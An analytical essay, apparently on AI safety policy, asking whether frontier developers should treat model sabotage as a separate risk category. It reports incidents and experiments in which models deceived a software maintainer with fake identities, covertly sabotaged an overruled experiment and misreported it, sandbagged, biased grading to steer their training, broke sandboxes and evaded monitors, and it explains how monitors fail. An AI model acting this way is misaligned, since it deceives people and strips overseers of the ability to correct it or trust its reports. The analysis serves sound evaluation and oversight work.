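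In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, it had set the task up wrongly, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI adds that it had no live monitoring built for the exercise and hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. An OpenAI spokesperson stresses in Axios' *Safety testers find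 more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. That is a fair caution about how common the behaviour might be, but it doesn't explain why a model would deceive a stranger to finish an exercise.

Of the three sets of incidents, this one comes closest to sabotage in its methods. The agent manipulated the maintainer, whose job was to decide whether code was safe, then concealed what it had done. If the maintainer had agreed, the malicious code would have entered software that other people use. But the project had not given the agent any special access, and the agent was still trying to solve the exercise and didn't attack AISI's own systems. Anthropic's pathways would not have covered the incident either, because the two pathways set outside Anthropic concern other AI developers and major governments'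 decisions.

Anthropic found that its models had not tried to evade oversight, but the finding doesn't cover this incident, which Anthropic planned to assess separately. The exception is important because this was the case with the clearest deception.

A cyber category would have covered the malicious code, but AISI had switched off the cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. A person reviewing the code prevented the worst outcome, and general network monitoring revealed what was happening. AISI plans to add monitoring that can block actions outside the exercise. Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor them in real time and state clearly what is off limits.

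### Where the safeguards applied

Anthropic already had a sabotage category and had been monitoring its internal coding agents when these incidents happened. It admits that its security work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Having a separate category had not led the company to monitor every place where its models could act. The category's pathways focused on important work inside AI companies and governments, and a hacking exercise with fictional targets seemed to have little to do with either.

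The setting in which a model runs can also change the risk greatly. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise outside systems during hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. If the chance of sabotage fell as sharply, q in the earlier example would drop from 10% to below 0.1%, and the added risk from 0.1 points to less than 0.001. This single test covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so the result may not carry over to subtler sabotage. Still, it suggests that a developer should estimate q separately for each important use of a model.

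OpenAI has since created a separate process for reporting misalignment. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the first cases under it, several of which had nothing to do with weapons or hacking exercises. In one, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model asked for earnings figures used access keys without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. Neither caused severe harm. The altered summaries could matter most by raising other risks, because a model that can remove its own constraints could do so during far more dangerous work. OpenAI could record that behaviour without first deciding which severe harm it might lead to.

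## Whether sabotage can be measured, and what thresholds follow

A developer that accepts sabotage as a separate risk still needs a way to tell which models pose it. OpenAI reserves its main list for areas with mature evaluations. Sabotage tests have improved a good deal since OpenAI wrote that rule in 2025, but no sabotage test has a score as easy to interpret as a biology test score.

### Why a sabotage test differs from a biology test

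On a biology test with an answer key, a model that scores 70% has roughly that level of knowledge, whether or not it detects the test. A low score could reflect ignorance or sandbagging, but testers can usually trust a high one.

Good behaviour in a test of whether a model is inclined to commit sabotage is reassuring, but a model that recognises the test can behave well on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which Mythos 5 was shown a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, which a machine was about to dispense with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model called this a "classic agentic safety test", worked out what the correct behaviour would be and settled on it. Testers can't tell from this result whether it would have done the same for a real patient.

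Tests of ability have a different problem. A model that is good at deceiving its overseers may also be good at deceiving the people who measure deception, so low scores are least reliable for the models most able to deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Anthropic found a related case when it tested Claude Mythos Preview's AI research ability. The model had several submissions that were unfairly good, and it deliberately chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. It seems to have been hiding a shortcut rather than an ability.

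The risk of sabotage depends on a model's inclination and access as well as its ability, so even an accurate measure of ability would not be enough to determine it. For its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. A model that can hide its tampering in only 4% of attempts but tries every day could easily be more dangerous than one that can hide it in half of all attempts but almost never tries.

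In the same report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The model was more capable, and because it was reliable, staff used it more widely, often with more permissions and less supervision. If Anthropic had looked only at the model's inclinations, it would have concluded that the risk had fallen.

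### Hidden tasks, secrets and unspoken reasoning

Anthropic's tests of covert ability start by telling the model to be secretive. In SHADE-Arena, one set of these tests, the model has to finish an ordinary assignment and a secret second task without a monitor noticing the second. Earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote out long reasoning, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. On a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own work, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the setting.

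Because the instructions give the model its motive, these results are almost no evidence of whether it would choose to do such things. The results also depend on the monitor. Of 69 runs of the private test in which Mythos Preview completed the secret task, Anthropic's earlier monitor flagged 70% and a newer one flagged 93%, so the same model appeared much less stealthy under the newer monitor.

A success rate is also hard to convert into a level of risk. If each attempt has an independent 3.8% chance of succeeding unnoticed, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.962¹⁰, or about 32%. That would be alarming if the developer ignored failed attempts, but much less so if it investigated the first one it caught.

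Anthropic also tested whether the model could choose when to attempt sabotage. With the best-performing instruction to be careful, Mythos Preview attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on the private test, so the SHADE-Arena result may be a coincidence. But the success rate on tasks the model chooses is probably closer to what a developer needs to know, since a model trying to avoid detection would have no reason to attempt every task.

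In the test of secret keeping, an AI investigator tries to extract a password from the model over a long conversation. None of the recent Claude models protected the password reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, which is odd because Mythos Preview is generally more capable. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Mythos Preview was sandbagging but thought it unlikely, because it did as well as other models in most situations and was mainly worse against one kind of attack.

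Opaque reasoning means working something out without writing down the relevant steps. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was apparently not hiding a private code in the wording. From this and other evidence, Anthropic concludes that the model would be much worse at complex tasks if it had to keep the steps out of its written reasoning. This conclusion is less reassuring about sandbagging, since Anthropic acknowledges that subtle underperformance may not need many steps.

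Anthropic's defence of these tests is partly circular. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could have sandbagged so plausibly without leaving signs in its written reasoning. But a model that could keep its intentions out of that reasoning would leave no signs there, and this ability is one of those being tested. Anthropic does have some independent evidence, since the maths problems gave the model no obvious reason to underperform and scores on the secret tasks had risen believably from one model generation to the next.

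In biology, a developer can check for sandbagging by training the model on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. This is harder with secrecy, because training a model to get past a monitor might teach it a skill it never had, and its score would then be too high. Anthropic suggests training the model to hold a hidden goal and watching how well it conceals the goal during realistic work, but had not done this for Mythos Preview.

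### Finding a model that holds back

Researchers can study sandbagging more easily by deliberately training models to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide an ability unless they received a password, and another team had to work out which of five models were hiding something. The second team classified one of the five correctly, or two when it could also train the models. Some of the sandbagging models escaped detection by imitating weaker models, and harmless quirks in other models caused false alarms.

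However, training on a single correct demonstration was enough to recover the full ability of every sandbagging model. So a developer may be able to find out what a model can do without proving that it was holding back. For a biology threshold, knowing what the model can do is more useful than knowing whether it held back. The researchers warn that models which decide to sandbag through their own reasoning may be harder to retrain than those with a built-in password.

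The method also needs a correct answer to train on. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a person or a weaker model usually has to judge work that affects safety, such as security reviews, without an answer key. If a model finds six flaws in a program and reports four, the reviewer may never learn about the other two. According to *Propensities Please* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that underperformance is relative to a model's true ability, which may be unknown.

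### What simulations show about inclination

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage that nobody had requested. In one simulation, a model was the main research agent on a fictional safety project. The project lead had overruled the model's objection to a planned experiment, and the model then had a chance to interfere with the training run.

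Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. In the clearest case, it arranged for the experiment to have no effect, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs. Several of them often blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

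This is good evidence that at least one frontier model will sabotage research under some conditions without being told to, but it doesn't reliably show how often. By the researchers' statistical method, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. The researchers also searched for scenarios that produced failures, and refined this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the results to rank models.

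In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, more often than any other model's. The model still acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs, and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made sabotage more or less likely.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be completed only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This looks like a large improvement in the models' inclinations, but Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voice suspicion of being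 tested more often than any other recent Claude, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

To estimate how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects results, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Mythos 5 and reran 200 audit scenarios. One of the three suppression methods clearly reduced the model's talk of being tested and increased its misbehaviour, mostly in small ways such as accepting an authorisation it couldn't verify. Power-seeking and self-preservation stayed rare. This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat better behaved than it is. However, the increase may be partly an artefact, because suppressing unrelated activity sometimes had an effect of similar size.

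A model's suspicion that it is being tested is difficult to measure. Anthropic used two methods based on the model's internal activity, and a third in which it asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the exchange was a test. All three distinguished tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly about which tests aroused the most suspicion. Scenarios based on real work at Anthropic aroused the least.

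More realistic scenarios may help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that better simulations of the working environment made ordinary tasks almost indistinguishable from real use. The models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high. Anthropic notes that this would matter less if models were equally suspicious in real emergencies, but it has no comparable real cases to check.

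Very rare sabotage could escape even a perfectly realistic test. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of misbehaving in 1,000 test runs, but would misbehave about 100 times over a million runs in use. Anthropic therefore asked models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. They could do this under some artificial conditions, though Mythos Preview was worse at it than its predecessors. Under more realistic conditions, their rate fell to zero. That is mildly reassuring about models that would deliberately limit how often they misbehave, but a model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances doesn't need to control its rate.

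Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving monitors another chance to catch it. It calculates that a model with many independent opportunities would have only about a 37% chance of attacking exactly once, even if it chose the ideal rate for doing so. The calculation is correct, but the other 63% includes cases in which the model never attacks. At that rate, about 58% of the cases with any attack have exactly one. A developer therefore can't count on a second attempt from a model that attacks so rarely, although, as Anthropic points out, a model would struggle to hit the ideal rate.

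### When another model marks the test

Developers rely on AI models to read test transcripts because there are far too many for people to read. This adds a source of error that a multiple-choice biology test doesn't have. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an AI grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but when people reviewed a sample of the flagged runs, all of them were false alarms.

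A grader could also bias its judgments deliberately. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them only whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no, but the researchers told the models that developers would use a "no" to train future models out of such refusals.

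Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would discourage refusals, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the models were adjusting their answers to influence training. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

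Stricter definitions cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. An explicit option to decline also helped, but some models still gave wrong answers when they could have declined. The experiment measures inclination more directly than the secret tasks do, because nobody asked for a false answer. Its results also mean that developers should not assume a grader is neutral, particularly one from the same family as the model being tested.

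### Google's shortcut result

Developers often look for sabotage by reading a model's written reasoning, and Google has shown how training can make this less useful. The finding comes from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run put direct pressure on the written reasoning, in effect penalising the model for admitting to shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task properly.

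Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

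Google compared this with a similar run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused their decline in the first one, though a small run can't establish how strong the effect would be in a frontier model. The result shows that training can weaken the link between what a model does and what it discloses. It doesn't show that the model planned to deceive anyone, because training could have removed the mentions without giving it that aim.

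Anthropic made a similar mistake when training models it later used. A technical error exposed written reasoning to the reward process in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the models, but says it may have affected the abilities that its tests of secrecy and opaque reasoning measure, which is another reason to treat those scores cautiously.

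A developer may also lack the right test when it needs one. Cheng notes that the benchmark that showed Gemini 3.1 Pro to be unusually good at controlling its written reasoning did not exist when Google released the model. The same model concealed its interference in 11 of 20 simulated runs.

### Three ways to set a threshold

Because these measurements are so uncertain, the design of a threshold matters a great deal. Let c be a model's measured ability to undermine oversight, and C the level at which the developer starts to worry. Let s be the model's score on a biology test, T the biology threshold, and h the largest number of points by which deliberate underperformance might have lowered s.

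| Design | Extra requirements apply when | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sabotage threshold | c ≥ C | Google's stealth level; Anthropic's threshold also needs heavy reliance and access |
| Requirement that depends on another domain | c ≥ C and s ≥ T | OpenAI's rule on undermining safeguards |
| Correction to another domain's threshold | s + h ≥ T | OpenAI's rule on sandbagging |

If a biology threshold is 60% and a model scores 50% but could be hiding up to 15 points, its true score could be as high as 65%, so the developer treats the threshold as crossed. The same applies whenever this model could be hiding 10 points or more.

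It is hard to estimate h, the number of points a model might be hiding. Testers might train the model on correct answers and see how far its score rises. If it rose only to 53% and they thought at most 4 more points could be hidden, the upper bound would be 57%, below the 60% threshold. If they had no idea how much it was hiding, the only safe upper bound would be 100%, and every suspected model would cross the threshold. A developer could avoid estimating h for each model by assuming 15 points for all of them, which is the same as lowering the threshold to 45%. That is simpler and harder to dispute, but it puts safeguards on honest models that don't need them.

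A requirement that depends on another domain works properly only if the developer makes this correction first. In the example, the model could be both good at undermining oversight and above the biology threshold. But if it hid its biology ability, its raw score of 50% would exempt it from both the biology requirements and the rule for models that undermine oversight. OpenAI's sandbagging rule can prevent this, but only if testers suspect something is wrong.

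### One model under three frameworks

The correction does not help with a model whose only danger is sabotage. Suppose a model completes 30% of secret tasks unnoticed but scores 20% in biology, and is just as far from the thresholds for cyberattack and automated AI research as it is from the one for biology. Adding 15 points raises its biology score to 35%, still far below the threshold of 60%. The table shows what each company's published rules would require if this model wrote much of its developer's code, and if it only answered customers' questions in a chat window.

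| Framework | Writes much of the company's code | Only answers customers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably meets the sabotage threshold; the company must cover the risk in its reports | Does not meet the threshold, because it lacks access |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No requirement for undermining safeguards or for autonomy | No requirement |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably reaches the stealth level; Google must assess the remaining risk, but needs no safety case | Same level and same assessment, though the risk should be much lower |

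OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the largest gap. Its rules on undermining safeguards and on long-range autonomy apply only if the model is High or Critical in another category, and this one isn't. The sandbagging rule applies but changes nothing. OpenAI's newer internal monitoring and its separate legal framework could cover the model, but neither closes the gap in the Preparedness Framework.

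Anthropic's sabotage category does not apply to the chat version, which is reasonable as long as staff notice when someone connects that version to the company's code. Google would already have examined the model by then, because Google's stealth level depends on what a model could do without extra safeguards.

A model this lopsided may be uncommon. A model that can hide tampering in software usually has some skill at cyberattack too, and OpenAI already treats many of its models as High for biology. But a developer could create such a model by removing dangerous biology from its training data, which might put it below the biology threshold. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the model could then also lose its protections against undermining safeguards, even though it had become no worse at deceiving its overseers.

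### Too many alarms from weak tests

The main objection to a separate threshold is that it might apply to almost every frontier model. Anthropic judged in February that some of its models already met its sabotage threshold, and later models have been more capable and had wider access. If every new model meets the threshold, it no longer helps a company decide which models need special care. Assessment could also become a formality, with staff producing a similar report each time.

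How serious this is depends on what a developer must do when the threshold is crossed. A false alarm that leads to an investigation takes up some staff time, so the threshold can be fairly sensitive. If the developer had to halt all internal use, it would need much better evidence and would be under pressure to interpret ambiguous results in the model's favor. The modest consequences of crossing Anthropic's threshold therefore suit the quality of the tests.

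It is also unclear where to set the limit, because nobody has established which success rate on secret tasks would make a catastrophe plausible. Mythos Preview's rate of 3.8% would exceed a limit of 1% but not one of 5%. In biology, a developer can at least compare how far novices get with and without the model. Sabotage has no equivalent test, because the harm depends on work that differs from company to company.

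Developers fill this gap with judgement, even in biology, where the tests are more mature. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi asks what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's second biology threshold. For now, a precise number for sabotage would probably give a false impression of rigour.

Weak tests can also miss a dangerous model. Anthropic once trained a model to plant bugs only after it had worked across several sessions that shared a memory file. The company's monitoring caught the model but its alignment audit did not, although earlier audits had caught most of the other models that Anthropic had deliberately corrupted. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal use. The best human strategy got past the monitor almost every time, while the monitor flagged 14 of 15 groups of model-written attacks. Anthropic could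 reasonably conclude that Mythos Preview was unlikely to defeat the monitor reliably, but a low sabotage score would be a poor reason to switch the monitor off.

### Triggers based on access

A developer could avoid some of these problems by basing its requirements on what a model is allowed to do. For example, it could require monitoring and an assessment for any model allowed to change training code, run safety experiments without review or alter the systems that watch other models. A model can't avoid such a rule by sandbagging, because the developer grants the permissions and can check them before running any test.

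Several companies already do part of this. Anthropic's threshold includes heavy reliance and access to sensitive assets, Google's rules refer to high-risk internal deployments, and OpenAI monitors internal models that use tools. METR's pilot study of models inside four companies considered access alongside ability and inclination. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarizes its conclusion as being that models now have the means, the motive and the opportunity. He adds that no existing regulation is designed to measure the danger from models that companies use internally before release.

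An access trigger would apply to many harmless models, because almost any coding assistant can alter something important. Monitoring is expensive, so the developer would still need ability tests to decide how strong the safeguards should be. A weak model with access to training code might get routine code review, while a stealthy one might get continuous monitoring and limits on what it could change alone. An unreliable test could then lead to the wrong level of protection but could not remove protection altogether.

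The rule would also have to cover changes to a model's tools. The corrupted model that went undetected in Anthropic's audit misbehaved only when it had a memory file that persisted between sessions, which the company did not normally use at the time. A developer that later added such a feature would have created a new risk without changing the model or giving it access to any new system.

Recorded permissions can also be wrong. In the incidents of summer 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it, so a trigger based on recorded permissions would have treated them as isolated. To use access as a trigger, a developer has to check regularly what its models can actually reach.

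## What each classification does to a safety case

A developer has to argue that its models are safe in several domains, and much of the evidence in each domain comes from the same tests, monitors and staff. If a model were undermining its overseers, several of those arguments could fail together. How the developer classifies sabotage affects where it deals with that possibility and whether anyone notices that the arguments share a weakness.

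### Three ways to build the argument

One option is a separate sabotage case that stands beside the cases for biology, cyberattack and automated research. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which the company published in February 2026 and later included in its wider risk report, is an example. It rests on four claims:

- Models that Anthropic trains by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals.
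- The company's tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- It is not good enough at unwritten reasoning or long-term planning to do ambitious harm in the presence of Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic doesn't think any of the first three is enough alone. Specialists can develop an argument like this in depth, but the people who write the biology case may never use it.

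A developer could instead repeat a claim about sabotage in every domain's case. The biology case would include evidence that the model had not deliberately underperformed on the biology tests or interfered with the biology filters, and the cyber case would do the same for its own tests and filters. This puts the claim next to the evidence that depends on it, but coverage can be uneven. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a section on deliberate underperformance in its weapons chapter but not in its cyberattack chapter.

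The remaining option is a shared module. The developer makes the argument about sabotage once and cites it as a premise in every other case. If new evidence weakens the module, the developer knows which other cases to reopen. But the module has to supply what each case needs. A biologist can't determine whether a score of 40% on a particular test is genuine from a finding that catastrophic sabotage is very unlikely.

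### The premise behind a failed biology test

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help a novice make a weapon because it scored 40% on a biology test, and any model capable of helping would score at least 60%. The conclusion follows only if the model was trying to do well. This premise is easy to leave out because people who take exams usually want to pass.

The assumption that the model is trying its best can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose the developer initially sees a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. The test misses 5% of capable models that try their best, and incapable models always fail. If sandbagging is impossible, a failed test lowers the chance of dangerous ability from 30% to 2.1%. If a capable model has a 10% chance of sandbagging, and always fails when it does, the chance falls only to 5.9%. Even a perfect test, which caught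 every capable model that tried, would leave it at 4.1%. To get below 4.1%, the developer needs evidence about sandbagging, which more biology questions won't provide.

A control argument has a similar gap. The developer shows that its filters stop dangerous requests, but assumes that the filters in use are the ones it tested and that no model has weakened them since. That assumption is harder to defend when models write and review much of the company's code.

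### How Anthropic divides the harm

Anthropic rebuilt its argument for the August report. The new argument starts with the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, after safeguards, and then divides that total into parts.

Anthropic's argument separates harm that comes through its eight pathways from harm by any other route. It also distinguishes misalignment that emerges naturally in training from misalignment that a person or another model engineered, for example by corrupting training data. Most of the argument concerns what Anthropic calls the covered risk, which is natural misalignment acting through the eight pathways.

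Anthropic then sorts the covered risk by type. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing would probably reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. thezvi objects that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which would make context-dependent misalignment at least as dangerous as pervasive misalignment.

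For each type, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The table shows where five of the eight claims enter the calculation.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
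| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | One estimate covers chance and harm together: low (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient basis for the analysis, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is not one of these estimates, but most of them depend on it.

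thezvi accepts the division as true by definition but doubts that anyone could measure the parts. The division is still useful, because a critic can object to a particular claim and see which part of the total would change.

### The eight claims

For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the faults it knows about are concerning but not catastrophic, and come mostly from models trying too hard to finish a task. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is hard to detect. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Mythos 5 agent deceived a software maintainer, so the evidence for this claim about known misalignment had a significant gap.

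Claim 3 depends on several kinds of evidence. Earlier models with similar training showed no severe, pervasive misalignment in wide use. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were not subtle. The company also thinks such misalignment is unlikely to first appear after release without any sign in training, and it trusts its alignment tests to find it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident that training would not accidentally produce misalignment on this scale.

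The evidence for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because testers have fewer chances to see narrow misbehaviour. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the pathways, and thinks current models aren't capable enough. thezvi considers these arguments weak and mostly an appeal to experience, but thinks the claim is probably true.

For reversible harm inside the company, other than widespread sandbagging, Claim 5 depends on four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent most of the harm. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Some evidence on the third step comes from thezvi, who reports that a second stage of Anthropic's monitoring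 reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

In Claim 6, Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. thezvi disagrees even with this, because undetected misalignment probably hasn't been dealt with either. That seems right, since the safeguards would have to work after Anthropic's tests had already missed something that should have been easy to see.

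Claim 7 depends on Anthropic's best efforts to imagine what could go wrong. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to engineer misalignment without being noticed, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But thezvi points out that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more damage than they intended.

Anthropic presents its overall rating of "low" as a precaution, but thezvi notes that Claim 8 already sets a minimum of "low". If the engineered part of the risk is low rather than very low, the total can't be very low, however strong the rest of the argument is.

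### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities, because the company often treats a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence that the models aren't misaligned. That is reasonable only if a misaligned model would probably give itself away.

Suppose Anthropic starts with a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals. If its tests would expose 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If such models are good at hiding and the tests would expose only 20% of them, the same result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

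Covert capabilities would also weaken the safeguards. Suppose safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm from a model that hides badly, and 70% from one that hides well. Multiplying the two factors gives about 0.05% in the first case and 2.8% in the second, before counting how severe the harm would be. If Claim 1 is wrong, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 50. Because the same ability would undermine both factors, a developer that checked them separately might wrongly treat their errors as independent.

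Claim 8 depends least on Claim 1 because it is partly about human motives. Claim 7 could be false even if Claim 1 were true, since a model that is bad at deception might still do harm in a way nobody had listed.

Claim 1 also isn't enough to support the argument. When Anthropic searched its own test records, it found three break-ins that it had not noticed before. It found no attempt to evade oversight in any of them. People can miss behaviour that a model isn't hiding. thezvi thinks that Claim 1 is probably true for now, but that even a complete lack of covert capabilities would not provide high assurance.

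### Whether the other chapters use the answer

In the summary of its February report, Anthropic connects sabotage to automated research but not to weapons. It says automated research could lead to catastrophe if AI had dangerous goals of its own, and lists "ongoing assessment for dangerous goals" among the safeguards. It mentions neither the goals nor the assessment under the two weapons categories.

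Sandbagging is a bigger problem for the safety case on novel weapons than for the one on known weapons. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to help experts make novel weapons, and the only current safeguard in the summary was "ongoing capabilities monitoring". Both the argument and the safeguard depend on tests of the model's ability, so sandbagging could defeat both. For known weapons, Anthropic relied on filters and other controls, and already assumed that the model had a great deal of relevant knowledge.

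The sabotage chapter of the same report includes a section on whether sandbagging could distort the evidence about the model's limited abilities. Anthropic (2025) had likewise asked in its pilot sabotage report whether deception could distort the evidence for its first two claims. Neither weapons chapter in the February report has such a section. The biologists may still have considered the problem, but nothing in the report's structure indicates that their conclusions depend on the sabotage findings.

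Even if the weapons chapters cited Anthropic's overall verdict on sabotage, it would not quite settle whether a model had hidden what it knew during testing. The closest pathways concern a model that underperforms while helping with safety research, but in a biology test the model is the subject of the research. A model could also hide its knowledge of biology without contributing to a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, if the danger came later from a human who obtained its help. Claim 1 would be more useful to a biologist than the overall verdict, because Anthropic's definition of covert capabilities includes undermining the oversight used to evaluate models.

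The August report's chapter on automated research is more closely linked to misalignment. thezvi reports that, for models that greatly accelerate research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, search them for worrying behaviour by people and models, and assess alignment regularly. Much of the evidence from these logs and assessments would be just as useful in a sabotage case.

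Anthropic's verdict on automated research still assumes that the model made an honest effort, however. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, which uses solved problems from the company's past work. That is well below the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute, but the argument needs some reason to believe that the model wasn't hiding enough ability to close the gap of about 22 points. Anthropic also has less other evidence than it used to. According to Axios, the company said that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements.

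A different kind of failure has weakened the known weapons case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters did not cover some of the company's traffic. Nobody has suggested a model caused this, but if an accidental gap can last eleven months, Anthropic can't assume it would quickly notice a deliberate one.

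thezvi also infers from the August report that people no longer carry out most of the company's internal code reviews, and that Claude Opus 4.8 does them. One Claude model could therefore write a change to a weapons filter and another could approve it. A case that relies on that filter needs a premise about the models' behaviour, and the misalignment chapter is where Anthropic examines that premise.

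### When two safeguards fail together

A simple example shows what a developer can miss if it treats its cases as unrelated. Suppose the safeguards for biology and cyberattack each fail 5% of the time when no sabotage occurs. There is a 10% chance of sabotage, which raises the failure rate of both to 50%. Each then fails

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

of the time. The chance that both fail is

0.9 × 5% × 5% + 0.1 × 50% × 50% = 2.7%

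A developer that assumed the failures were independent would multiply 9.5% by 9.5% and get 0.9%, a third of the true figure.

In this example, sabotage accounts for about 92% of the cases in which both safeguards fail. If the biology safeguards have failed, the chance that the cyber safeguards have also failed is 29%, compared with 9.5% when the state of the biology safeguards is unknown. A developer that finds a serious failure in one domain should therefore check the safeguards in the others.

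With a separate sabotage case, the biology team might report 5% and leave sabotage to somebody else. If every case repeated the sabotage claim, both teams would correctly report 9.5%, but someone might still multiply the two figures and get 0.9%. A shared module would make it easier to see that both figures include the same 10%.

The example also helps in choosing safeguards:

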